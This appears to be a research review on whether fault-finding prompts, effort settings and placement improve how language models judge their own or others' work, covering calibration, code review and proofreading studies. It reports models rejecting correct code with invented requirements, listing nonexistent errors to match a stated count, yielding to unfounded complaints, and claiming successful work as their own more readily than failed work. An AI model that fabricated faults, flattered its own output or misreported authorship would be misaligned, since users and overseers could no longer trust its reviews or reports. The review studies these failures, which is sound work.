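*JudgeSense* measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that is always wrong in the same way would get a perfect score. Nobody outside the project checked that the paired prompts call for the same judgment. This matters because an earlier version, which the team withdrew, exaggerated disagreement by including a prompt that reversed the meaning of the answer.

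The same problem can arise with fault-finding prompts. If one framing asks "is this correct?" and the other asks "is there a bug?", a model that tends to answer yes will look lenient under the first and harsh under the second. Both framings should therefore end with the same question.

### What else has to stay the same?

The framings also need the same rubric and scale, because verdicts can vary more on a scale with more ratings. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five coherence ratings to high and low, the loss from rewording fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Khullar and colleagues used the same ten-point rubric for code correctness in all their placements.

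The amount of work each reviewer does is harder to equalise. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the fault-finding reviewer took nearly twice as many steps as the neutral one. Both reviewers need the same tools and the same limits on steps and tokens, but this may not be enough, because the neutral reviewer can stop before reaching the limits. It would help to add a third condition with a neutral prompt that requires the reviewer to work for as long as the fault-finder does. The limits must also be high enough for a long review to reach its verdict.

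Reviewers in different contexts may have different information. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review code, documents and presentation scripts, either in the session that produced them or in a fresh one. The same-session reviewer saw the whole conversation, while the fresh one saw only the finished work. As *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out, this comparison changes both the context and whether the reviewer can see the original request. Without the request, a reviewer of the function that computes a mean couldn't know that an empty list should return 0. Song also ran fresh reviews that included the original prompt, which helps separate the two changes. But some of the reviews were in different languages, which is another possible cause of any difference in the results.

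A fair test needs correct answers as well as faulty ones. Song planted exactly five errors in each of 30 pieces of work, so the experiment couldn't measure how often reviewers would reject sound work. Reviewers did lose marks for findings that matched no planted error, but some of those findings could have been real faults already in the work.

Finally, researchers should vary the stated author separately from the answer's position in the conversation, as Khullar and colleagues did with insecure code. If they had named the model as author only in the inline condition, they couldn't have separated the effect of the label from the effect of position.

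### Testing for changes that matter

Another way to get matched right and wrong answers is to edit the same text in two ways, one that should change the verdict and one that shouldn't. Chen, Chen and colleagues (not the team behind the restaurant study) did this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026). Seven models judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more forceful, for example by removing "may". Control edits changed only features such as format or word order.

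Chen and colleagues report two numbers. Invariance is the share of control edits after which the verdict stays the same, and sensitivity (here a proportion, not d′) is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes. Both are needed because a model that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance, and a model that changes its verdict after every edit has perfect sensitivity.

The team used one family of models to write the edits, another to check them and others to judge them. Three human annotators then decided whether each edit made the claim stronger, and confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to do so. The team discarded two of the five types of control edit because the annotators disagreed about them too often. Early attempts to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim had inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Planted errors and supposedly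 clean answers both need this kind of check.

To keep strictness from distorting the comparison, the researchers collected graded scores and chose a cut-off for each model that left its verdict unchanged on at least 90% of control edits. At those cut-offs, the models left their verdicts unchanged on an average of 94.5% of control edits but changed them on only 31.9% of meaningful edits. Even the most sensitive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on only 56.1%. The models detected 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim and 26.2% of those that made it more forceful. The researchers also say in the abstract that asking for accuracy affects these two kinds of overclaiming in opposite ways, but they later state that they didn't measure this.

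The same method would work for comparing neutral and fault-finding prompts. A researcher could set a separate cut-off for each so that both flag, say, 10% of correct answers, and then compare how many wrong answers each one flags. A prompt that only lowered every estimate would show no advantage. The two rates may match only roughly if a model uses only a few different scores. In the study by Chen and colleagues, invariance at the chosen cut-offs ranged from 90.6% to 97.9%, so some models faced a stricter test than others.

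### Why inline checking is hard to test this way

An inline checker that works in a later turn fits the paired design fairly well. A researcher can send the model the original request, its saved answer as the reply, and then a request to assess that answer. This nearly reproduces the original conversation, although any hidden reasoning behind the answer may be missing.

The framings are harder to compare fairly when the model writes and assesses its answer in the same turn, because the instruction to assess comes before the answer. An instruction to look for faults may lead the model to write a more careful answer. If so, the model would be assessing different answers under the neutral and fault-finding framings.

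Khullar and colleagues describe a partial solution. The model writes an answer and rates it in one response, and the researchers save the answer to be rated again in a later turn and in a new context. (The paper is inconsistent here, since its limitations section says the same-turn answers came from a model that wasn't told to rate them.) This puts the same answers in all three placements, but only for one wording. A second wording would produce a second set of answers, and researchers could have the later-turn and new-context reviewers assess both sets to see whether one is easier to judge.

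The alternative is prefilling, in which a researcher could insert the saved answer at the start of the model's response, as though the model had written it, and let the model continue with a rating. Khullar and colleagues couldn't do this with reasoning models, partly because the interfaces don't allow it. Prefilling would also create a mismatch between the model's reasoning about the answer and its reasoning about the rating.

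Where prefilling is possible, the model may not treat the inserted text as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose between pairs such as indie and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which each model had a stable preference. They then inserted text arguing for the other option and asked the models whether they had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 said it hadn't written 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never said this about text it had written. With the most helpful prompt, it recognised 95% of insertions into its reasoning. It also often returned to its usual preference without saying that the text wasn't its own, so asking about authorship doesn't reveal every effect of prefilling.

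On coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found that some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. This could bias a test of inline checking. If a model is lenient towards work it thinks is its own, and is less likely to think failed code is its own, it will judge wrong answers more harshly for a reason unrelated to their faults. Claude Opus 4.6, however, disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

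An answer with planted errors is no longer entirely the model's own text, so for inline checking it is safer to use mistakes the model made naturally, with enough questions to provide both right and wrong answers. If researchers have to prefill text, they can ask the model who wrote it, but only after the model has given its verdict. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) instead warns the model at the start that there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the beginning of its response. That suits a study of whether models recognise inserted text, but in a study of self-assessment the warning could change the verdict.

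### The full design

A factorial design tests every combination of its variables. Here that means two wordings and three placements, or six cells. Existing studies fill five of them:

| | Same turn | Later turn | New context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | Khullar and colleagues | Khullar and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Khullar and colleagues; Kaddour and colleagues |
| Fault-finding wording | None | Huang and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |

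These results can't be treated as one experiment because the studies used different models, tasks and scores. Huang and colleagues also measured accuracy after revision rather than the verdicts themselves. Song's reviews produced lists of errors instead of verdicts on whole answers, so they are hard to fit into the comparison. No study that is easy to find on arXiv tests the same answers in all six cells.

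Such a study would be feasible. With 200 answers, six cells, five paraphrases per cell and two runs of each prompt, it would need 12,000 assessments, less than half the number Zhang collected. These assessments wouldn't all be independent, because each answer would be assessed 60 times. Bellibatlu and colleagues deal with a similar problem by resampling the items with replacement 2,000 times, keeping all the verdicts on an item together, and recalculating the result each time. The spread of the recalculated results shows how much the result depends on which items happened to be in the test.

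Testing every combination of wording and placement would also show whether the effect of wording depends on placement. Suppose a fault-finding instruction raises AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80 in a later turn of the same conversation, but only from 0.80 to 0.82 in a new context. The instruction would then mostly compensate for a weakness of checking in the same conversation, and a neutral prompt in a new context would reach the same 0.80. If the instruction instead added 0.10 in both places, it would be worth using even in a new context.

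## Does asking a model to find faults improve its estimate of success?

Kaddour and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far between neutral and fault-finding reviews of the same work. They took 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which coding agents change real software projects and tests check the results. The changes average 107 lines across 4.1 files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

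For each task, a new agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the existing code. Afterwards, it also saw the patch and received either a neutral prompt to review the patch or a fault-finding prompt stating that its job was to find problems. The reviewers could read and search the code but could not see the test results.

In one task, an identifier was missing from the search results of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields that the search fetches. The neutral reviewer noted that this matched how the code handled similar identifiers, and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The fault-finding reviewer read further and found that a later function, which assembles the response, would still leave the identifier out. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

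Kaddour and colleagues open their paper with an example chosen to illustrate the benefit of looking for faults. The patch in this example failed, but the neutral reviewer had estimated a 92% chance of success, and the fault-finding reviewer, which raised only minor concerns, had estimated 85%.

### Calibration improved for all three models

| Model | Patches correct | Review | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
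|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | Neutral | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | | Fault-finding | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | Neutral | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | | Fault-finding | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | Neutral | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | | Fault-finding | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Overconfidence fell for every model, and ECE and the Brier score improved. Neutral reviewers gave 72% of the failing patches at least a 70% chance of being correct, while fault-finding reviewers did so for only 45%. Kaddour and colleagues don't give a matching pair of figures for the working patches, so it isn't clear how many of those the fault-finding reviewers came to doubt.

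The estimates were still far too high. Fault-finding reviewers gave an average of 61% for GPT's patches, 62% for Gemini's and 47% for Claude's. A reviewer that always answered 50% would have scored better on both measures for all three models, although for Claude the margin is only 0.01. Its Brier score would have been 0.25 for each model, and its ECE would have been 0.15 for GPT, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.23 for Claude.

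### How much would lower estimates achieve on their own?

When only 22% to 35% of patches are correct and the estimates average 61% or more, almost any reduction in the estimates improves calibration. The published averages are enough to work out roughly how much of the gain this explains. If a reviewer lowers every estimate by the same amount *s*, then

new Brier score = old Brier score − 2 × *s* × overconfidence + *s*²

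In this formula, overconfidence is measured before the change. The next table applies it to the neutral estimates, with *s* set to the average drop under the fault-finding prompt.

| Model | Average drop | Neutral Brier | Neutral Brier after a uniform drop | Fault-finding Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

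Lowering every estimate by the same amount produces nearly all of the improvement for GPT and Gemini and about three quarters of it for Claude. This calculation is approximate because an estimate already near zero can't fall by the full amount.

The same drop would make the estimates less accurate where most patches are correct. If the average estimates stayed the same, the neutral prompt's average would be closer to the true success rate than the fault-finding prompt's once more than about 54% of Claude's patches, 68% of GPT's or 70% of Gemini's were correct. The estimates would probably rise on easier tasks, so the real thresholds could be higher.

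Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through the work, and these had a better ECE than the fault-finding reviewer's even though they barely separated successes from failures. Halfway through Claude's tasks, the ECE was 0.19, against 0.24 for the fault-finding reviewer, but the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. Three quarters of the way through GPT's tasks, the ECE was also 0.19, against 0.30 for the fault-finding reviewer, and the AUROC was 0.53. Estimates had fallen as the work went on, and Claude's fell slightly more on tasks that it went on to solve (by 0.46) than on tasks that it failed (by 0.38). By ECE, the team's conclusion that fault-finding gives the best calibration holds only if these mid-task estimates are left out.

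Taking the lower of GPT's estimates from before and after the work had a similar effect without any new instruction. It reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.32, close to the fault-finding reviewer's 0.30. Taking the higher of the two separated GPT's good patches from its bad ones better than any other method in the study, raising AUROC from 0.58 to 0.68, but it also had the worst calibration, with an ECE of 0.44.

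Kaddour and colleagues also compared fault-finding with recalibration for GPT. Platt scaling of the neutral estimates produced an ECE of 0.01. They don't mention setting aside any patches to test the scaling. If they fitted and scored it on the same 100 patches, an ECE near zero was almost guaranteed. Platt scaling makes the average estimate match the base rate, and when the original estimates contain little information about which patches work, it also moves them all close to that average.

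On 100 new tasks of the same difficulty, the ECE would probably be around 0.05, because the share of successes varies by chance. That is still much lower than 0.30, so recalibration would still give GPT better calibration than fault-finding does. The team doesn't report recalibrated scores for Gemini or Claude, but there is no obvious reason the result would differ.

### Did the reviewers become better at telling patches apart?

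Recalibration can't improve discrimination, so the stronger case for fault-finding depends on whether reviewers lowered their estimates more for failing patches than for passing ones. For each patch, Kaddour and colleagues subtracted the fault-finding estimate from the neutral one, then averaged these drops separately for passing and failing patches.

| Model | Drop on passing patches | Drop on failing patches | p-value for the difference |
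|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The paper calls GPT's change a pure uniform shift and says that the framing gives Gemini and Claude a "genuinely better signal". The claim about Gemini and Claude is stronger than the data allow, because neither difference is statistically significant and the averages for passing patches come from only 22 patches for Gemini and 27 for Claude. If the true effects are as large as the observed ones, a study would need roughly 270 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting Claude's effect and roughly 440 for Gemini's.

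There is still some evidence of a real effect. The drop was larger on failing patches for all three models, though for GPT the difference was tiny. If the three experiments are treated as independent, their combined p-value is about 0.05. This overstates the evidence because all three models attempted the same 100 tasks, but the pattern is worth testing on a larger sample.

Fault-finding could help Gemini in a way that recalibration couldn't. The neutral reviewer gave nearly all of Gemini's patches a chance of success close to 100%, and recalibration can't separate patches with the same estimate. A prompt that spreads those estimates out could rank more of the good patches above the bad ones. However, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's fault-finding AUROC is 0.43 to 0.70, which includes 0.5, so the new ranking may be no better than random.

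Claude has the best result, with an AUROC of 0.64 (interval 0.51 to 0.76), but its estimate before any work began also had an AUROC of 0.64. GPT's early estimate had an AUROC of 0.62, higher than either review of the finished patch.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes a reviewer pay less attention to how hard the task is. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the model gave a 45% chance of success because the exact name of a setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. After seeing a patch whose logic looked sound, it gave 82%, but the patch failed. If this explanation is right, asking for faults may only restore the attention to difficulty that the neutral reviewer lost by looking at the patch.

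The advantage of the early estimates is uncertain. Kaddour and colleagues state it without qualification in the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, but in the preprint they add that the differences aren't always significant. The preprint's wording is more accurate, since the intervals for GPT largely overlap: 0.50 to 0.75 for the early estimate and 0.46 to 0.70 for the neutral review.

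### Could extra effort explain the improvement?

The fault-finding reviewers took nearly twice as many steps as the neutral ones, so the extra steps could explain any improvement in discrimination. In the OpenLibrary case, the deciding fact was in a function that the neutral reviewer didn't mention. Telling that reviewer to keep reading might have worked as well as telling it to find problems.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) kept the prompt's wording fixed and varied effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed the same 90 patches at low, medium and high effort. The prompt told them to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Every patch had passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong according to a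 stricter set of tests and the researchers' own checks.

High effort reduced the share of wrong patches that Opus accepted from 67% to 45%. For Sonnet the share fell from 65% to 49%, and for Haiku from 78% to 51%. The difference was statistically reliable for Opus and Haiku. The team preregistered only the Opus experiment, publishing its hypotheses and analysis plan before running the main reviews.

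With more effort, the reviewers seem to have found more real faults. In most rejections of wrong patches, they named the defect that the stricter test had checked for, and higher effort produced more of these rejections. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two of the three models under test, judged whether a review named the defect, and no person checked their judgments. Across all nine combinations of model and effort, reviewers rejected the patch in 205 of 495 reviews of wrong patches (41%) and 27 of 315 reviews of correct ones (9%).

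The result depends on how strictly one defines a wrong patch. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the user's request may not have required the behaviour that the patch got wrong. Without those 32, high effort no longer had a statistically reliable advantage for any model, though the remaining 23 were enough to detect only a large difference. The experiment also differs from the self-assessment that Kaddour and colleagues studied, because the patches came from other developers' agents and the reviewers could run code.

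Shen and colleagues nevertheless show that a model can catch more bad patches without any change in the prompt's wording. Telling a reviewer to find problems could still be a practical way to keep it looking, since with a neutral prompt it may stop once the patch looks reasonable. But someone who can set the effort level might gain little from adding the instruction.

Extra work doesn't always lead to better results either. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude reviewed existing patches for 44 coding tasks and could revise them. Each review continued from the conversation that had produced the patch. An ordinary review averaged 14.9 turns, and a review guided by detailed checking procedures averaged 26. The original patches solved 33 tasks, compared with 33 after the guided review and 32 after the ordinary one.

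This comparison measures repair as well as assessment, and the procedures told the model how to check its assumptions instead of just telling it to find faults. Three quarters of the patches were already correct, so the reviews had few errors to fix. On a larger set of 500 tasks, guided review repaired eight failing patches and broke two working ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11). That part of the study did not compare guided review with ordinary review.

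Those reviews took place inside the original conversation, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used only separate judges. A model that has just written a patch still has its reasoning for the patch in context. Fault-finding wording might help more there, because there is more bias toward approval to correct, or less, because the model's review tends to stay consistent with its earlier reasoning. The experiment by Kaddour and colleagues can't distinguish between these possibilities.

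### Do the models disagree more usefully?

Kaddour and colleagues report another benefit, that fault-finding "breaks false consensus". They converted each estimate into a prediction of success or failure, with a cut-off at 50%, and counted how often all three models agreed. When the models made their estimates before the work, they agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. With fault-finding reviews, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct.

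The models agreed and were correct on about 17% of the 100 tasks, up only from 11%, while the share on which they agreed and were wrong fell from about 76% to 27%. Most of the change was therefore a drop in wrong agreements, which lower estimates alone could produce. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, so it predicted success almost every time. When the models were asked to find faults, their average estimates were between 47% and 62%, close enough to the cut-off that small differences between models put them on opposite sides.

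The comparison also changes both the wording and the timing, since the first set of estimates came before the work and the second came after it. Comparing neutral and fault-finding reviews of the finished patches would isolate the effect of the wording, but the team doesn't report that comparison.

In a smaller test with 25 patches per condition, the team checked whether models were overconfident because they favoured their own work. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's patches 51%. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's patches 91%. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and those patches were correct more often on the full set of tasks. Since Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own, favouritism can't explain why both models were overconfident.

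### Does repeated self-critique improve stated confidence?

*CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated self-critique on factual and mathematical questions. Four models answered each question with a confidence score, then reconsidered their answers five times. Each time, the prompt showed the model the question and all its earlier responses, and asked it to consider ambiguities and overlooked steps before giving a new answer and score. The wording was fairly neutral, inviting improvements without saying that the answer was wrong.

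On average across models, self-critique slightly improved ECE and AUROC on mathematics but made both worse on factual questions, whether they needed one fact or several. Zong and colleagues conclude that prompting a model to critique itself isn't enough to produce reliable confidence scores.

Results for two small models show how modest the changes were:

| Model | Type of question | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
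|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | One fact | 0.195 | 0.238 | 0.628 | 0.630 |
| | Several facts | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.612 | 0.603 |
| | Mathematics | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.571 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | One fact | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.598 | 0.602 |
| | Several facts | 0.261 | 0.278 | 0.559 | 0.541 |
| | Mathematics | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.274 | 0.271 |

ECE rose in all six cases, even on mathematics, and AUROC changed by at most 0.018. On mathematics, the DeepSeek model had an AUROC of about 0.27, so it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and self-critique did not correct this. When the models instead rated their uncertainty about the question as a whole, ECE rose in three cases and fell in three.

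Self-critique didn't consistently lower models' confidence, either. Over the five rounds, Llama's confidence fell on the three benchmarks that Zong and colleagues checked, while Qwen's rose. They suggest that repetition amplifies each model's existing tendency. A fault-finding prompt might have lowered the confidence of more models, but Zong and colleagues didn't test one.

The models could also change their answers in each round, so the scores before and after may not refer to the same answers. Accuracy changed little, by at most about two and a half points in the cases above. A larger concern is that these models are old and far weaker than those available in late 2026.

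Critiques worked better as training material. Zong and colleagues had GPT-4o compare a model's answers with reference solutions and write critiques explaining whether the model's confidence was too high or too low, then trained the model on these critiques. On questions that needed several facts, Qwen's ECE fell from 0.226 to 0.179 and its AUROC rose from 0.612 to 0.644. These critiques drew on the correct answers, which a model doesn't have when it critiques itself.

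### Would newer models give the same results?

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison by Kaddour and colleagues on newer models, but related experiments suggest what a replication might find. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026), who works at Google, tested only Google models, five versions of Gemini from 3.5 Flash-Lite to 4.0 Argon. In one experiment, a model judged whether a patch met each of its requirements, received a complaint that gave no failing case, and then judged the unchanged patch again.

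Across 10,323 of these checks, the complaint lowered confidence by about the same amount whether or not the patch met the requirement. The strongest models lost more confidence when the patch met the requirement than when it didn't. A complaint differs from a request to look for faults because it asserts that something is wrong and puts social pressure on the model to agree. But it produced the same uniform shift in these later models that Kaddour and colleagues found with GPT-5.2-Codex.

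A more specific instruction gave better results. Bui had models list the main claims a draft answer depended on, estimate the chance that each was true, and recheck the least certain one before submitting. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, this reduced overconfidence by 11 to 21 percentage points in the four models tested. Gemini 4.0 Argon's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 46.6%, and its Brier score improved from 0.438 to 0.344.

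A constant estimate of 47% would have given Argon a Brier score of about 0.25, so even after the recheck, its confidence was a poor predictor of whether its answers were correct. Argon's actual score may also have improved only because its confidence fell on every answer. But accuracy rose by one to five points for all four models, so rechecking the weakest claim probably fixed some mistakes.

Bui also found that models estimated the chance of meeting a single requirement much more accurately than the chance that a whole patch was correct, because one missed edge case makes the patch fail. Kaddour and colleagues asked for an estimate of the whole patch. A fault-finding reviewer might be better at telling success from failure if it estimated each requirement separately, but neither study tested this.

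## Does fault-finding lead to rejecting correct answers?

Most of the patches that Kaddour and colleagues tested were wrong, so a harsher reviewer had few correct ones to reject. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* measures how often a harsher reviewer rejects correct code, using a set of programs half of which are correct.

The researchers used three collections of short Python tasks: HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task has a written description, one program that meets it and one with a known fault, for a total of more than 1,400 programs. Five models reviewed the programs without running any code: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral Small 3.1. The programs came from the benchmarks, so the models were reviewing code they had not written (off-policy). All five models are much less capable than those available in late 2026.

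The team compared three prompts:

1. **Verdict only.** Does the code meet the requirement? Answer yes or no.
2. **Verdict and explanation.** Answer yes or no, then briefly explain why the code does or doesn't meet the requirement.
3. **Verdict, explanation and fix.** Answer yes or no. If the answer was no, explain what is wrong and then correct the code.

None of these prompts tells the model to look for faults, so they are milder than an adversarial instruction. But the third comes close, because everything the model is told to write after the verdict is about what is wrong with the program.

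### More rejections, but no better discrimination

When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty MBPP programs and rejected 184 correct ones. When also asked to explain its verdict, it accepted no faulty programs but rejected about 380 correct ones. When asked for a fix as well, it rejected 451 correct programs and still accepted almost no faulty ones. The counts and percentages imply that there were 513 correct and 513 faulty programs. GPT-4o's accuracy therefore fell from 80% to 63% and then to about 56%, compared with the 50% it would have scored by rejecting every program.

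The paper treats correct code as the positive class, so its false negatives are false alarms in this report's terms, and its false positives are missed faults. The table restates the MBPP results in these terms and adds d′ and *c*, using the adjustment for extreme rates described earlier. A lower *c* means a stricter reviewer.

| Model | Prompt | Hits | False alarms | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
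| GPT-4o | Verdict only | 96.3% | 35.9% | 2.14 | −0.71 |
| | With explanation | 100% | 74.1% | 2.45 | −1.87 |
| | With explanation and fix | About 100% | 87.9% | 1.93 if it missed none | −2.13 if it missed none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict only | 93.4% | 58.5% | 1.29 | −0.86 |
| | With explanation and fix | 94.6% | 62.3% | 1.28 | −0.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict only | 89.7% | 34.7% | 1.65 | −0.43 |
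| | With explanation and fix | 92.3% | 39.6% | 1.68 | −0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Verdict only | 96.4% | 74.7% | 1.13 | −1.23 |
| | With explanation and fix | 98.1% | 88.2% | 0.88 | −1.62 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Verdict only | 94.8% | 60.9% | 1.34 | −0.94 |
| | With explanation and fix | 95.7% | 74.3% | 1.05 | −1.18 |

All five models became stricter under the third prompt, and none clearly became better at telling faulty programs from correct ones. For Claude and Gemini, d′ hardly changed. It fell for Llama and Mistral, but each of their d′ values has a standard error of 0.10 to 0.15, so the drops could be due to chance.

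GPT-4o's d′ rose from 2.14 to 2.45 with the explanation prompt, but this apparent gain depends on its perfect hit rate. If it had missed one of the 513 faulty programs, d′ would have been 2.11 and the gain would have disappeared. GPT-4o clearly became stricter, but the data can't establish whether it also became slightly better at telling faulty programs from correct ones.

An explanation alone didn't always make reviewers stricter. On MBPP, it raised Llama's false alarm rate to 91.9% but lowered Mistral's to 47.8%, and it changed Claude's and Gemini's by less than three percentage points.

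The smaller increases may not be reliable. The researchers report the third prompt's error rates again in a later experiment, and some differ considerably from the first results. Claude's false alarm rate on HumanEval was 36.0% in the first results and 46.0% in the second. That difference is as large as the original increase from the verdict-only prompt (26.2%) to the third prompt. Gemini's false alarm rate on MBPP fell from 39.6% to 30.1%, which is below its verdict-only rate. For GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral on MBPP, each model's two rates were within three points of each other, so the evidence of over-rejection is much stronger for those models.

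Jin and Chen (2025) found the same pattern in an earlier experiment that used only correct programs, reported in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the HumanEval programs when asked only for a verdict, 22.0% when also asked for an explanation, and 11.0% when asked for an explanation and a fix. The later study's acceptance rates are higher (73.8%, 41.5% and 26.8%), but the decline is similarly steep.

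### Why would a request for reasons change the verdict?

In both longer prompts, the model gives its verdict before writing any analysis. Unless the model reasons before answering, this makes it hard to believe the researchers' suggestion that the longer prompts make models audit the code more deeply. Being asked to explain or repair the code afterwards seems to be enough to make GPT-4o reject it.

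A model that rejects a program has to give a reason, even if the program is correct. The team sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without an example that would show the failure. In another 14.1% it invented a requirement, in 13.2% it claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and in 11.7% it misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

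GPT-4o occasionally gave reasons that supported the code it had rejected. An automated check using GPT-4o found 61 explanations that contradicted their verdicts. In 93% of these, the verdict was no but the explanation was favourable. Gemini tended instead to accept a program and then describe a defect in it.

When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty program, its explanation matched the recorded type of bug in only 58% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so its high hit rate doesn't mean it found the faults. Its explanations matched the recorded symptom much more often, but a symptom can be as general as "incorrect output".

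Some of the supposed false alarms may be reasonable objections, because a one-sentence task description can allow several behaviours and the benchmark's solution implements only one. But this can't explain why the same program passes under one prompt and fails under another.

Jin and Chen tried two prompts that put the analysis before the verdict and dropped the request for a fix. The first had the model list the description's requirements and check the code against each, similar to the requirement-by-requirement judgments in Bui's study. The second had it summarise what the code should do and what it does, then compare the two. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs rose from 52.4% to 72.0% with the first prompt and 85.4% with the second. Results were less consistent on MBPP, where the first prompt lowered acceptance from 63.7% to 48.3%. The experiment included no faulty programs,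 so the improved scores could reflect leniency rather than better judgment.

### Running the proposed fix

The later study has a remedy that doesn't rely on wording. When a reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix, a filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. It then handles four cases:

- If both versions pass and behave the same way, the fix was unnecessary, so the filter changes the verdict to yes.
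- If the original passes and the fix fails, the reviewer has broken working code, and the verdict also becomes yes.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's tests alone and lets the model judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in front of it. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

Averaged across the five models, false alarms fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Missed faults rose by no more than 2.5 points for any model on any benchmark. For Llama on MBPP, false alarms fell from 90.8% to 23.6% while misses rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%. This raised d′ from about 0.8 to 2.8, a far larger gain than any change in wording produced.

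However, much of this improvement comes from the benchmark's own tests. Those tests largely define which programs count as correct, so someone who has them could run them and skip the reviewer. It is harder, and more useful, to filter rejections in a project without good tests. There the filter would depend on tests that GPT-4o writes, and the published results don't separately report how much those tests contribute. The filter also acts only on rejections, so it can't catch faults that the reviewer missed.

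### Telling the model how many errors to expect

Some critic prompts ask for a specific number of problems. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested how stating a number affects proofreading. Six models listed the grammatical errors in 123 short passages from essays by learners of English. A human annotator had found three to seven errors in each passage. One prompt asked whether there were any errors, another stated that there were some, and three gave an exact number: the true count, two more, or two fewer.

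For each passage, the high prompt gave an error count four higher than the low prompt did. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the high prompt than with the low one, and they repeated the inflated number exactly in at least 93% of their responses. The increase was only 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and both reported too few errors under every prompt.

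In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o initially found only "theirselves". When the prompt claimed that there were six errors, GPT-4o listed "theirselves" again and added five false ones. It reported four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks and wrongly called an article unnecessary. It still missed the other three real errors.

Telling the models the true number of errors made them look much better than they were. In a version of the test with 83 passages, where the models also had to write out the corrected text, their score for reporting the right number of errors rose by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their score for making the right corrections rose by only 0.04. Yang concludes that evaluators shouldn't reveal the expected number and should check which errors a model found as well as how many.

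Yang matched the errors that models described to the annotator's corrections, and all six models scored higher when told too low a number of errors than when told too high a number. Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 0.56 with the low number and 0.46 with the high one, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.28 and 0.17. This measure penalises false claims more than omissions, so it favours shorter lists. Still, the result suggests that the models can to some degree tell which of their findings are most reliable, and that the stated number determines how many they report. On a passage with four errors, Haiku 4.5 listed 11 when asked an open question, but only two, both real, when told that there were two.

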